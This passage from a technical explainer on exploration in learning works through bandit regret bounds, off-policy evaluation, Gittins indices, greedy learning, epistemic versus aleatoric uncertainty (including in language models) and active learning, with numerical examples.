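$D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two payment rates. It measures how much evidence one play of B gives, on average, that B's rate is 0.5 rather than 0.6. If B's rate were slightly above 0.6, a learner that gave up on B would lose some reward in every remaining round, so it has to keep the risk of this mistake to roughly 1 in $T$. That requires evidence of about $\ln T$. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives $9.21/0.0204 \approx 451$ plays of B and a regret of about 45.

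UCB1's guarantee of 737 is 16 times the lower limit. Auer and colleagues explain most of the difference by noting that $D$ is at least twice the squared gap, which makes the constant in their bound at least 16 times the one in the lower limit. Their more complicated UCB2 can bring the constant down almost to the value the lower limit's constant would have if $D$ were exactly twice the squared gap. According to Foster and Rakhlin, a refinement called KL-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins constant itself.

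The figure of 45 is a benchmark for long games, not a strict minimum for 10,000 rounds. Explore-then-commit with 275 trials per arm has a regret of only 36, but choosing 275 requires knowing the gap in advance.

### When the payments are not random

All of these methods assume that each arm's average reward is fixed. UCB1 is also predictable, because past rewards fully determine its choices. With two arms, an adversary who knows the rule could set the reward to 0 on the arm UCB1 is about to play and 1 on the other. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 would earn nothing, while the rewards on one of the arms would total at least 5,000.

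Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapt Hedge to this setting. Their algorithm, EXP3, gives each arm a weight of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Set the probabilities to $p_i = (1-\gamma)\, w_i / \sum_j w_j + \gamma/K$. The second term ensures that every arm gets some plays.
2. Draw an arm from these probabilities and observe its reward $x$.
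3. Estimate the reward of the chosen arm as $\hat{x}_i = x/p_i$ and that of every other arm as 0.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{\gamma \hat{x}_i/K}$.

Step 3 substitutes an estimate for the feedback that Hedge would need. Suppose the learner plays B with probability 0.2 and B would pay 1 in this round. The estimate is $1/0.2 = 5$ one time in five and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, which is B's actual reward. In general, if arm $i$ would pay $x$ and the learner plays it with probability $p_i > 0$, the estimate averages $p_i \cdot x/p_i = x$. Dividing by the probability compensates for the times the learner plays another arm and doesn't see the reward.

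The estimates are noisier than the true rewards, which increases Hedge's regret bound. One term in the bound comes from overreacting to single rounds, and it grows with the squares of the numbers Hedge receives, weighted by the probabilities. For true rewards between 0 and 1, this weighted sum is at most 1. When Hedge receives the estimates instead, arm $i$ contributes $p_i \cdot p_i \cdot (x_i/p_i)^2 = x_i^2$ on average, so the sum over all arms can reach $K$. Making the term $K$ times as large reduces the best learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ and increases the regret bound by the same factor.

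EXP3's regret bound is $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,640, compared with 152 for Hedge under full feedback. Limited feedback accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ in this gap, and the rest comes from the constants in the two proofs.

For two arms, EXP3's bound is about 310, which is lower than UCB1's 737 even though it holds under weaker assumptions. Over a million rounds, EXP3's bound is higher, at about 3,100 compared with 1,100 for UCB1, because it grows with $\sqrt{T}$ while UCB1's grows with $\ln T$.

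Regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is unavoidable even without an adversary. Auer and colleagues prove that for every algorithm and every $T$, there are arms with fixed rates that force it. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bounds, because the hardest gap between arms depends on $T$. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that gap is on the order of 0.014, which is too small to detect quickly but large enough for the losses to add up.

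### Evaluating a policy that nobody ran

The estimate in step 3 can also use past records to evaluate a different policy. Suppose a hospital's program chose drug A with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.1 for each of 10,000 patients, and recorded each choice, its probability and the result. The hospital wants to know what fraction of patients would have recovered if all of them had received B. About 1,000 patients received B, and about 500 of them recovered. Each of these recoveries counts as $1/0.1 = 10$, so the estimate is $5{,}000/10{,}000 = 0.5$, which matches B's true cure rate.

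Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. For any policy $\pi$ that chooses action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{p_t}\, r_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the recorded probability of the action that the program took. If the log includes each patient's age, the hospital can evaluate "B for patients over 65 and A for everyone else" on the same data, along with thousands of other policies, without treating a single patient according to any of them. This requires that the recorded probabilities are correct and that future patients resemble the past ones.

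The estimate is more precise when the logged choices agree with the new policy more often. For "always B", the standard error is about 0.022, compared with 0.005 if the hospital had given B to all 10,000 patients. If the program had chosen B with a probability of only 0.001, the standard error would be 0.22, making the estimate nearly useless. If it had never chosen B, no calculation could recover B's results. A greedy program or UCB1 has this problem in every round, because each picks one arm with certainty.

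### The Bayesian optimum and incomplete learning

UCB1 and Thompson sampling are rules of thumb with good guarantees. A Bayesian learner could instead compute the best possible plan, given a prior and a *discount factor* $\beta$ below 1, which makes a reward $t$ rounds from now worth $\beta^t$ times as much as one now. In principle, it can work out the value of every choice in every state of knowledge, but the number of these states grows exponentially with the number of arms.

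John Gittins found a way around this, which requires looking at only one arm at a time. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes his index as the highest discounted average reward that a player could get from an arm if free to stop at any time $\tau$:

$$G = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau} \beta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau} \beta^t\right]}.$$

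Always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. An unknown arm's index is higher than its expected reward because the player can stop playing it. With $\beta = 0.9$ and every success rate equally likely, an untried arm has an expected reward of 0.5, but a player who stops at the first failure gets a discounted average of 0.68, so the index is at least that high. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) points out that all proofs of the optimality theorem need an infinite horizon and this exact form of discounting, and gives a two-round game in which the arm with the highest index is the wrong choice.

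Optimal play does not guarantee that the learner finds the better arm. Suppose the learner knows that B yields 0.5, and A is untried. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the optimal rule for this case: try the unknown arm as long as its index is above the sure reward. With $\beta = 0.9$, the learner tries A first. If A fails twice, its posterior is Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 0.25, so one more try would earn 0.25 less on average than playing B.

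To check whether another try of A is worthwhile, suppose generously that it would reveal A's exact rate. The learner could then switch to A for good if that rate were above 0.5. Averaged over the posterior, this gains $1/64 \approx 0.016$ per round. All future rounds together are worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ rounds today, so the total gain is about 0.14. This is less than the 0.25 the learner expects to lose on the try, so it should give up on A. It then gets no more data about A, so its beliefs never change and it plays B forever. If A's true rate is 0.6, the probability of two failures at the start is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so this perfectly rational learner ends up on the worse arm at least 16% of the time.

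Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that it can happen to an optimal player with two arms whose rewards are 0 or 1, and Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended the result in 2000 to discounted bandits more generally. More patience makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out. By the same calculation with $\beta = 0.999$, seven failures in a row at the start are enough to make the learner stop, which has a probability of about 0.16%.

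The result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists it among the field's "myths" when it is stated without that condition, because F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the index rule learns completely in the undiscounted case. With $\beta = 0.9$, everything after the 50th round makes up only about 0.5% of the total value, so a permanent mistake reduces that total only slightly. Regret weights all rounds equally, and by that measure the same mistake is as bad as the greedy learner's.

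### Whether deliberate exploration is necessary

Exploration has drawbacks that regret does not measure. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) note in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that exploration burdens today's users for the benefit of later ones, which may be unfair, and makes systems harder to build. It may also be impossible when users choose for themselves, since a shop cannot force its customers to try unpopular products. If greedy methods did well in most real problems, these would be good reasons not to explore.

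Slivkins and colleagues identify exactly when greedy learning succeeds, for problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. It fails when there is a *decoy*, which is a possible reward function that gives the arm the learner is stuck on its true reward but makes it the best arm. In the example, the decoy gives B a reward of 0.5 and A a reward of 0.4. The learner cannot distinguish the decoy from the true reward function using data from B alone, however much it collects.

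If the learner knew beforehand that the two rates add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because learning that B's rate is 0.5 would show that A's is 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy's regret grows at most logarithmically when there is no decoy. The same is true of almost any sensible algorithm, so the slow growth is due to the problem rather than to greedy. When there is a decoy, greedy gets stuck on it with positive probability, though that probability may be tiny.

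Greedy methods are easiest to defend when situations vary. Suppose drug A cures 80% of the youngest patients, and its cure rate falls in a straight line with age to 40% for the oldest, while B cures 50% at every age. If all ages are equally common, the averages are still 0.6 and 0.5. A greedy program fits a straight line to each drug's results. Suppose early bad luck puts its line for A too low by 0.2 at every age. If the program ignored age, an error of that size would make it stop using A. Because it accounts for age, A still looks better for the youngest quarter of patients, so the program keeps prescribing it to them, and their results pull the whole line back up without any deliberate exploration.

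Several papers prove versions of this idea. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) studies patients or users whose features include some random variation, and Slivkins and colleagues count it among the results showing that greedy learning has near-optimal regret in linear models. These results depend on the linear model as much as on the variation. If the program can generalize only between patients of nearly the same age, treating young patients successfully does not correct its error about middle-aged ones, and Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning then fails in almost all cases.

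A large number of arms can also help a greedy learner. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that, if good arms are common enough, a greedy method has an average regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds once there are more than about $\sqrt{T}$ arms (100 arms for 10,000 rounds). The learner abandons many good arms through bad luck, but with so many available, it will probably keep one that is nearly the best. This argument does not apply when there are only two arms.

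Experimental evidence on the need for exploration is mixed. Slivkins and colleagues report that large-scale tests confirm the need in some settings and show greedy learning doing well in others. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, found that simple heuristics such as epsilon-greedy beat algorithms with better guarantees in most settings. Epsilon-greedy still explores, so this result supports simple exploration rather than no exploration. Foster and Rakhlin report that companies including Uber and Expedia use an exploration method called SquareCB for one-step decisions. For problems with many steps, Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice.

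Greedy learning is therefore a reasonable choice when cases vary a lot and a simple model generalizes from one to another, but a poor one when there are two arms and all cases are identical. A greedy learner's own records cannot be used to tell which situation applies, because they contain almost no data on the arms it has dropped. A small amount of random choice helps protect against mistakes and adds little regret. In the example, choosing at random in 1% of rounds would add about 5 to the regret of a learner that has settled on A, and would give each arm about 50 random plays with known probabilities. That is enough to reveal a large mistake, but not to detect a gap of 0.1 reliably.

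## Measuring what a learner does not know

A learner that explores at random picks options it has measured well as often as those it has barely tried. To do better, it needs to estimate how much it still has to learn about each option, and it cannot do this from its predictions alone.

Suppose a learner has tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and has never tossed a second coin. At the start, it considered every bias (chance of heads) equally likely for both coins. It predicts a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of either coin. But if that toss came up heads, its prediction would rise to only 50.05% for the first coin, and to 66.7% for the second.

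The learner's uncertainty about the first coin is almost entirely *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from chance in the world and more data cannot reduce it. Much of its uncertainty about the second coin is *epistemic*, which comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it.

### Splitting the entropy

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability $p$ it is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 if the outcome is certain. If $\theta$ is the coin's unknown bias and $y$ the next toss, the entropy of the prediction splits into two parts:

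$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The expected entropy is what would remain, on average, if the learner knew the bias. The *mutual information* $I(y;\theta)$ is the number of bits the learner can expect the toss to reveal about the bias. For the untossed coin, $H(\theta)$ averages $1/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72$ bits over all biases from 0 to 1, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. A third coin, which has either two heads or two tails, shows the other extreme:

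| Coin | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| Never tossed | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call these the most widely used definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty in machine learning, but also criticize them.

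### Estimators and where they fail

For a coin, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. For a large neural network that calculation is far too expensive, so designers use substitutes.

**Visit counts** are the simplest measure, and UCB1's bonus relies on them. They work when the same few situations recur, but they ignore what one situation implies about another. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the example of an agent that travels through a network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has found that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Roads with features (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) both have a count of zero because the agent has never used either, but the first must cost 3 − 1 = 2, while the second could cost anything.

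**Disagreement among hypotheses** handles this correctly. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and treats a case as uncertain if they disagree about it. In another example from Li and his co-authors, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that eliminates pairs needs to see at most 89 uncertain evenings, while one that memorizes groups may need all 1,024. The method requires a list of hypotheses short enough to check and outcomes without noise, because a single noisy observation cannot rule a hypothesis out.

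**Gaussian processes** extend the idea to smooth functions, such as the temperature across a building. They treat the values at any set of points as jointly normal, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two points vary together. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the mean and variance after $T$ noisy measurements $y_T$:

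$$\mu_T(x) = k_T(x)^\top (K_T + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_T, \qquad \sigma_T^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_T(x)^\top (K_T + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_T(x).$$

Here $k_T(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and the measured points, $K_T$ contains those among the measured points, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose the variance is 1 everywhere before any measurement, and the noise variance is 0.01. One measurement lowers the variance to 0.20 at a point whose temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, but only to 0.99 where the correlation is 0.1.

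The measured values $y_T$ appear in the mean but not in the variance. Unless the learner also revised its kernel, a reading of 80°C in an office would leave it exactly as confident as a reading of 20°C. Computing time is another problem, because it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) reports that a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries on a ten-dimensional problem, while a neural network that estimated uncertainty only for the weights of its last layer completed all 4,000.

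**Distance to past data** takes even less computation to measure. The learner measures how far a new input lies from its training data, usually using features that a network has computed, and may ask for help if the distance is large. The road with features (0, 1, 1) shows that an unfamiliar input can still be predictable. The model can also consistently get a familiar input wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that distance-based methods do not account for such systematic errors.

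An **ensemble** is a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The spread of their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes how this can fail. If an agent has never found a reward, every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, so the spread vanishes even in places the agent has never visited.

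Their remedy is to add a fixed random function to each network and train the network so that the sum fits the data. Suppose the correct value at a tested point is 0.6, and the fixed functions of two networks give 0.2 and −0.3 there. The trainable parts then learn 0.4 and 0.9, so both sums are 0.6. At untested points, no data forces the trainable parts to compensate for the fixed ones, so the sums usually differ. With suitable noise added to the data, this method provably matches exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise. There is no such proof for deep networks, and the result depends on which random functions the designer chooses.

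*Dropout*, a popular alternative, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the output varies. Osband and his co-authors prove that this variation stays the same if every example in the data is repeated many times. Dropout therefore cannot distinguish one head in two tosses from 500 heads in 1,000.

**Epistemic neural networks** include ensembles as a special case. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, give the network a second input $z$, which the program draws at random. In an ensemble, $z$ is simply the number of the member. If the output changes with $z$, more data might settle the question. The network predicts two outcomes jointly by multiplying their probabilities for each $z$ and then averaging:

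$$\hat{P}(y_1, y_2) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\hat{P}(y_1 \mid x_1, z)\,\hat{P}(y_2 \mid x_2, z)\right].$$

Joint predictions distinguish the two coins. The chance that the next two tosses both land heads is about 1/4 for the coin with 1,000 tosses and 1/3 for the untossed one. An ordinary network that outputs 50% for each toss would give 1/4 for both coins. Osband, Wen and their co-authors prove that a network can score well on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. They also prove that a good enough score on joint predictions ensures near-optimal decisions.

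Their *epinet* is a small add-on that reads the features of an existing network along with $z$. It also contains a fixed random part, which its designers consider essential. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. The proof that an epinet's joint predictions can approach the optimum again covers only linear models with Gaussian noise. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has since used an epistemic neural network with 100 ensemble members to model human preferences.

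### Learners that may answer "don't know"

An estimate of uncertainty is most useful if it comes with a guarantee. Li and his co-authors define one called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". In each round an adversary picks an input, and the learner must either predict the correct value to within $\varepsilon$ or answer "don't know", in which case it sees an observation of the outcome. The whole run fails if a single prediction is inaccurate. The learner must keep the probability of failure below $\delta$ and can answer "don't know" only a limited number of times. Because the inputs can be anything, the guarantee also holds when the learner's own actions determine which inputs it sees next.

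This is expensive even for one coin. To state the bias to within $\varepsilon$, the learner must first answer "don't know"

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

times. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, that is 738 tosses. For 1 percentage point, it is 18,445.

A learner that must never be wrong may need to answer "don't know" many more times when there are many hypotheses. With the town's 1,000 weather models, the halving algorithm could make nine mistakes. A KWIK learner avoids these, but it may answer "don't know" on 999 nights, because each such night may eliminate only one model. Or suppose an inspector sees a series of components and knows that exactly one of 1,048,576 is faulty. An inspector who calls every component sound until the faulty one turns up makes only one mistake. A learner that must never be wrong has to answer "don't know" for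 every new component until the faulty one turns up, and could do so 1,048,575 times.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing the learner one mistake greatly reduces the number of "don't know" answers it needs. About $\sqrt{2N}$ are enough for $N$ hypotheses, or about 45 for the 1,000 models. The learner follows the majority if only a few models disagree with it and answers "don't know" otherwise. Each "don't know" then eliminates many models, and if the majority is wrong, only the few models that disagreed remain to be checked. This approach is reasonable in weather forecasting, but not where the one mistake could be fatal.

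### When every hypothesis is wrong

KWIK's accuracy guarantee assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, the learner is *misspecified*. Suppose a program assumes that a drug's cure rate is proportional to the dose, and thousands of patients have shown rates of 30% at 1 mg and 60% at 2 mg. Every hypothesis that still fits predicts about 90% at 3 mg. If the drug is toxic at that dose and cures only 20%, the program would still predict about 90% rather than answer "don't know", because its hypotheses agree.

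The main objection to relying on a learner's own uncertainty is that it reflects disagreement among the learner's hypotheses, and the learner can also make errors where they agree. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) adapt the KWIK definition to learners whose hypotheses can only approximate the truth. They find that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

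Misspecification can also make ignorance look like chance. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails but a learner assumes the tosses are independent, then after 1,000 tosses it arrives at the same figures as for the first coin, 0.9993 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.0007 bits of epistemic uncertainty. But each toss is determined by the one before it, and a learner whose hypotheses included alternation would soon predict the next toss.

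Jiménez and his co-authors show the same error in neural networks. Their artificial data follow a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise on the left and a smooth curve with a lot of noise on the right. On the left, an ensemble misses the true curve, but its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low, when the first should be low and the second high. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance it learns includes the squared error of the mean. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the mean is off by 0.5, the learned variance is about 0.26.

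They also compared an ensemble against 200 networks, trained from ten random starts on each of 20 data samples. The ensemble's spread was too small because its members all learned from the same sample and differed only in the randomness of their training.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies learners whose kernel can match the true function only to within $\varepsilon$. As data accumulate, the posterior variance goes to zero, but the part of the error bound that comes from $\varepsilon$ remains. The paper's regret bound over $n$ rounds includes a term of order $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million. Because it grows linearly with $n$, the bound does not establish that the learner is no-regret. Earlier bounds were worse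 because they multiplied this term by another factor that grows with $n$.

Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic errors, using held-out data or expert knowledge. But held-out data help only within the range they cover. Data from patients who took 1 mg or 2 mg cannot show what happens at 3 mg, so at that dose the program depends on someone who knows that the drug can be toxic.

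### Uncertainty in language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The entropy of these probabilities is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty, because it measures the spread over words rather than answers. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", for example, although both give the same answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that such measures depend on the length of the answer and cannot by themselves separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A wide spread is harmless if someone asks for the name of a fruit, and *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) calls this kind of randomness desirable because it keeps the model creative.

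Entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models often give every token of a wrong answer a probability above 0.999. *Semantic entropy* is meant to avoid this problem. It is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy over the groups. In one example, a small model answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The token entropy was 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Five samples from the same distribution as the first answer would almost certainly all have been D. The samples must therefore have been drawn with different settings, such as a higher temperature (more random sampling), and the semantic entropy depends on those settings.

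A more basic limit of repeated sampling is that the spread of samples from one model measures its total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone. A program that simulated tosses from its own predictions would get about half heads for both the familiar coin and the untossed one. The spread also misses consistent errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model produces five wrong answers with the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero.

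The spread may be inaccurate even as a measure of total uncertainty. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds that the more ambiguous the next token is, the harder its distribution is to learn, so a model's probabilities are least reliable where several continuations are reasonable.

### Criticism of the division itself

Some researchers doubt that uncertainty divides neatly into two kinds. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that accepted definitions contradict each other. For the coin with either two heads or two tails, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left, because only two remain. Definitions also differ on whether error from an overly simple model is epistemic, because a better model would remove it, or aleatoric, because more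 data would not.

*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that is called "irreducible". For example, a fair coin might be partly predictable if a camera recorded the speed and spin of each toss. In conversation, the model may only need to ask the user a question. If a user asks when "the king" died, no amount of training can tell the model which king the user means, but the user can clarify. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that handling such ambiguity is essential for reliable language models.

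Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and his co-authors cite experiments from 2024 in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, so they carried nearly the same information. This may be a fault of the estimators rather than the concepts. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses separate parts of a model for the two estimates. The epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the aleatoric estimate was almost the same for both. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among human annotators, but only in datasets that recorded it.

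Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from the decision the learner has to make, and define uncertainty as the loss it expects from its best available choice. This is the variance when the learner must name a number and is scored by squared error, and the entropy when it must state probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss. How much of the uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data the learner will collect.

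They regard mutual information as only an estimate of how far the entropy of predictions will eventually fall, and often a poor one when data are scarce. For the untossed coin, the estimate is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the entropy will end where it began, at 1 bit, and if it has two heads, the entropy will fall to zero. The estimate is an average over all the biases in the learner's prior, so its accuracy depends on that prior.

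## Choosing actions for the information they bring

A learner that can estimate what it doesn't know can choose the actions that will teach it most. Some knowledge would be useless to it, though, because no decision depends on it. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in later decisions from seeing a result before making them. If $y$ is the result and $R_b$ is the reward of action $b$, the value for each later decision is

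$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_b\, \mathbb{E}[R_b \mid y]\Big] - \max_b\, \mathbb{E}[R_b].$$

Suppose drug B cures 50% of patients, and a new drug A cures either 75% or 25%, with equal probability. Before any trial, both drugs have an expected cure rate of 50%. If the first patient on A recovers, A's expected rate rises to 62.5%, and a hospital should switch to it. If the patient doesn't recover, the hospital keeps using B, and later patients are no worse off. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the trial adds an expected half of 0.125, or about 0.06 cures, for each later patient.

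Now suppose A has only a 20% chance of being the good drug. One recovery raises A's expected rate to 46%, which is still below B's, so no single result can change the decision and one trial has zero value. But two recoveries in a row would raise A's rate to 60%. Trying A twice gains about 0.016 expected cures per later patient, or 16 for 1,000 patients, and gives up only 0.3 expected cures.

The *knowledge gradient*, a method that values each action by how much a single result would improve later decisions, never tries A in this case. Its expected regret over 10,000 patients is 500, and Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use the example to show that the method's regret can grow linearly. A learner could avoid the problem by valuing every possible sequence of trials, but Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large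 Language Model Agents*, note that this calculation is often intractable even in the simplest environments. They have language models carry out a form of Thompson sampling instead.

### Information gain and irrelevant facts

A cheaper measure ignores decisions altogether. The *expected information gain* of an action is the expected fall in entropy of the learner's beliefs about some unknown quantity $\theta$:

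$$H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\theta \mid y]\big].$$

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) traces this approach to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956. For drug A with its 20% chance, the entropy is 0.72 bits before the first trial and 0.60 bits on average after it. By this measure, the first trial is progress because it gains 0.12 bits on average, although that trial alone cannot change the decision.

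The same measure can reward useless research. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, a shop can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks their favourite from the selection, and the shop earns 1 point if it is their first choice overall, 1/2 if it is their second, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. Showing everything is always optimal, so knowing the customer's ranking has no value.

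If the shop shows all 100 products on the first customer visit, it learns the favourite. Showing everything again would earn 1 point and provide no new information. Leaving out the favourite would earn half a point and reveal the second choice, a gain of $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ bits. A program that values each bit at 0.1 points would score the second option at 1.16 and choose it, giving the customer a worse selection to learn a ranking that the program will never need.

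Houlsby and colleagues give reasons for using information gain anyway. The expected loss of later decisions often takes a lot of computation to calculate, and sometimes nobody knows yet what those decisions will be. For example, a laboratory may want a general model of a disease to serve many purposes.

### Choosing which labels to buy

*Active learning* applies these ideas to labels. The learner has many unlabelled cases, must request each label, and tries to learn an accurate rule from as few labels as possible. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls the number of labels needed the *label complexity*.

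The standard example is a threshold on a line, like the town's rule that frost follows any evening colder than $\theta$. The town has temperature records for 1,000 evenings but must pay an archivist to look up whether frost followed. Sorted from coldest to warmest, the evenings have a run of "frost" labels followed by a run of "no frost" labels. The learner asks for the label of the middle evening, which rules out half the possible positions of the switch, and then keeps halving the positions that remain. Ten labels are enough to find the switch, because it has 1,001 possible positions and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

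That gives an error of about 0.001, which would take on the order of 1,000 labels from randomly chosen evenings. For an error of one in a million, 20 chosen labels replace about a million random ones, as Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning*. An active learner picks the temperatures itself, whereas in the online version of this problem an adversary picked them and used the same halving to force an error every night.

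### Where the saving shrinks

The saving depends on the shape of the rule. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives cases where there is none, including rules that are positive only on an interval. A drug, for example, might work only within a range of doses. If that range covers 0.1% of the doses being considered, it could lie in any of 1,000 separate places, and each test checks only one. To get its error below 0.1%, the learner has to find the range, and it needs about 500 tests for an even chance of doing so, however it chooses them.

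If the range covers 20% of doses, about five random tests will find a dose that works. Two binary searches, of about ten tests each, then locate the two ends. The label complexity thus depends on the unknown rule, so we cannot tell in advance how many labels the learner will need.

Even for the narrow range, active testing needs far fewer tests than random testing if the hospital wants a much smaller error. About 1,000 tests will usually find the range, and about 40 more will locate its ends with an error of one in a million. Random testing would need around a million tests to do the same. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves more generally that, when labels contain no noise, any passive learning algorithm can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for all nontrivial rules.

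Noise does more lasting damage, because a single wrong answer sends the binary search into the wrong half. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten are correct is only 35%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority cuts the risk of a wrong turn anywhere in the search to about 8%, but requires 50 labels. Repetition helps only against independent errors. If the archive itself contains the wrong entry, the archivist will give the same wrong answer every time.

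In the worst case, active learning reduces the number of labels needed by only a constant factor. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best available rule and $\varepsilon$ the extra error the learner will accept. Dasgupta reports that, for a class of rules of fixed complexity, a passive learner needs on the order of $\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels and an active learner at least $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, with $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the passive learner needs 1,000 labels and the active learner at least 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the numbers rise to 100,000 and 10,000, so the saving is still at most tenfold.

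For two decades it was unclear whether active learning saves labels for every class of rules, because the known guarantees contained an extra factor that could cancel the saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes that factor from the leading term and proves that every class benefits. The fraction of the passive learner's labels that an active learner needs is proportional to $\nu$, the error rate of the best rule in the class, so the saving is smaller when that rule errs often.

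### How a learner can bias its own data

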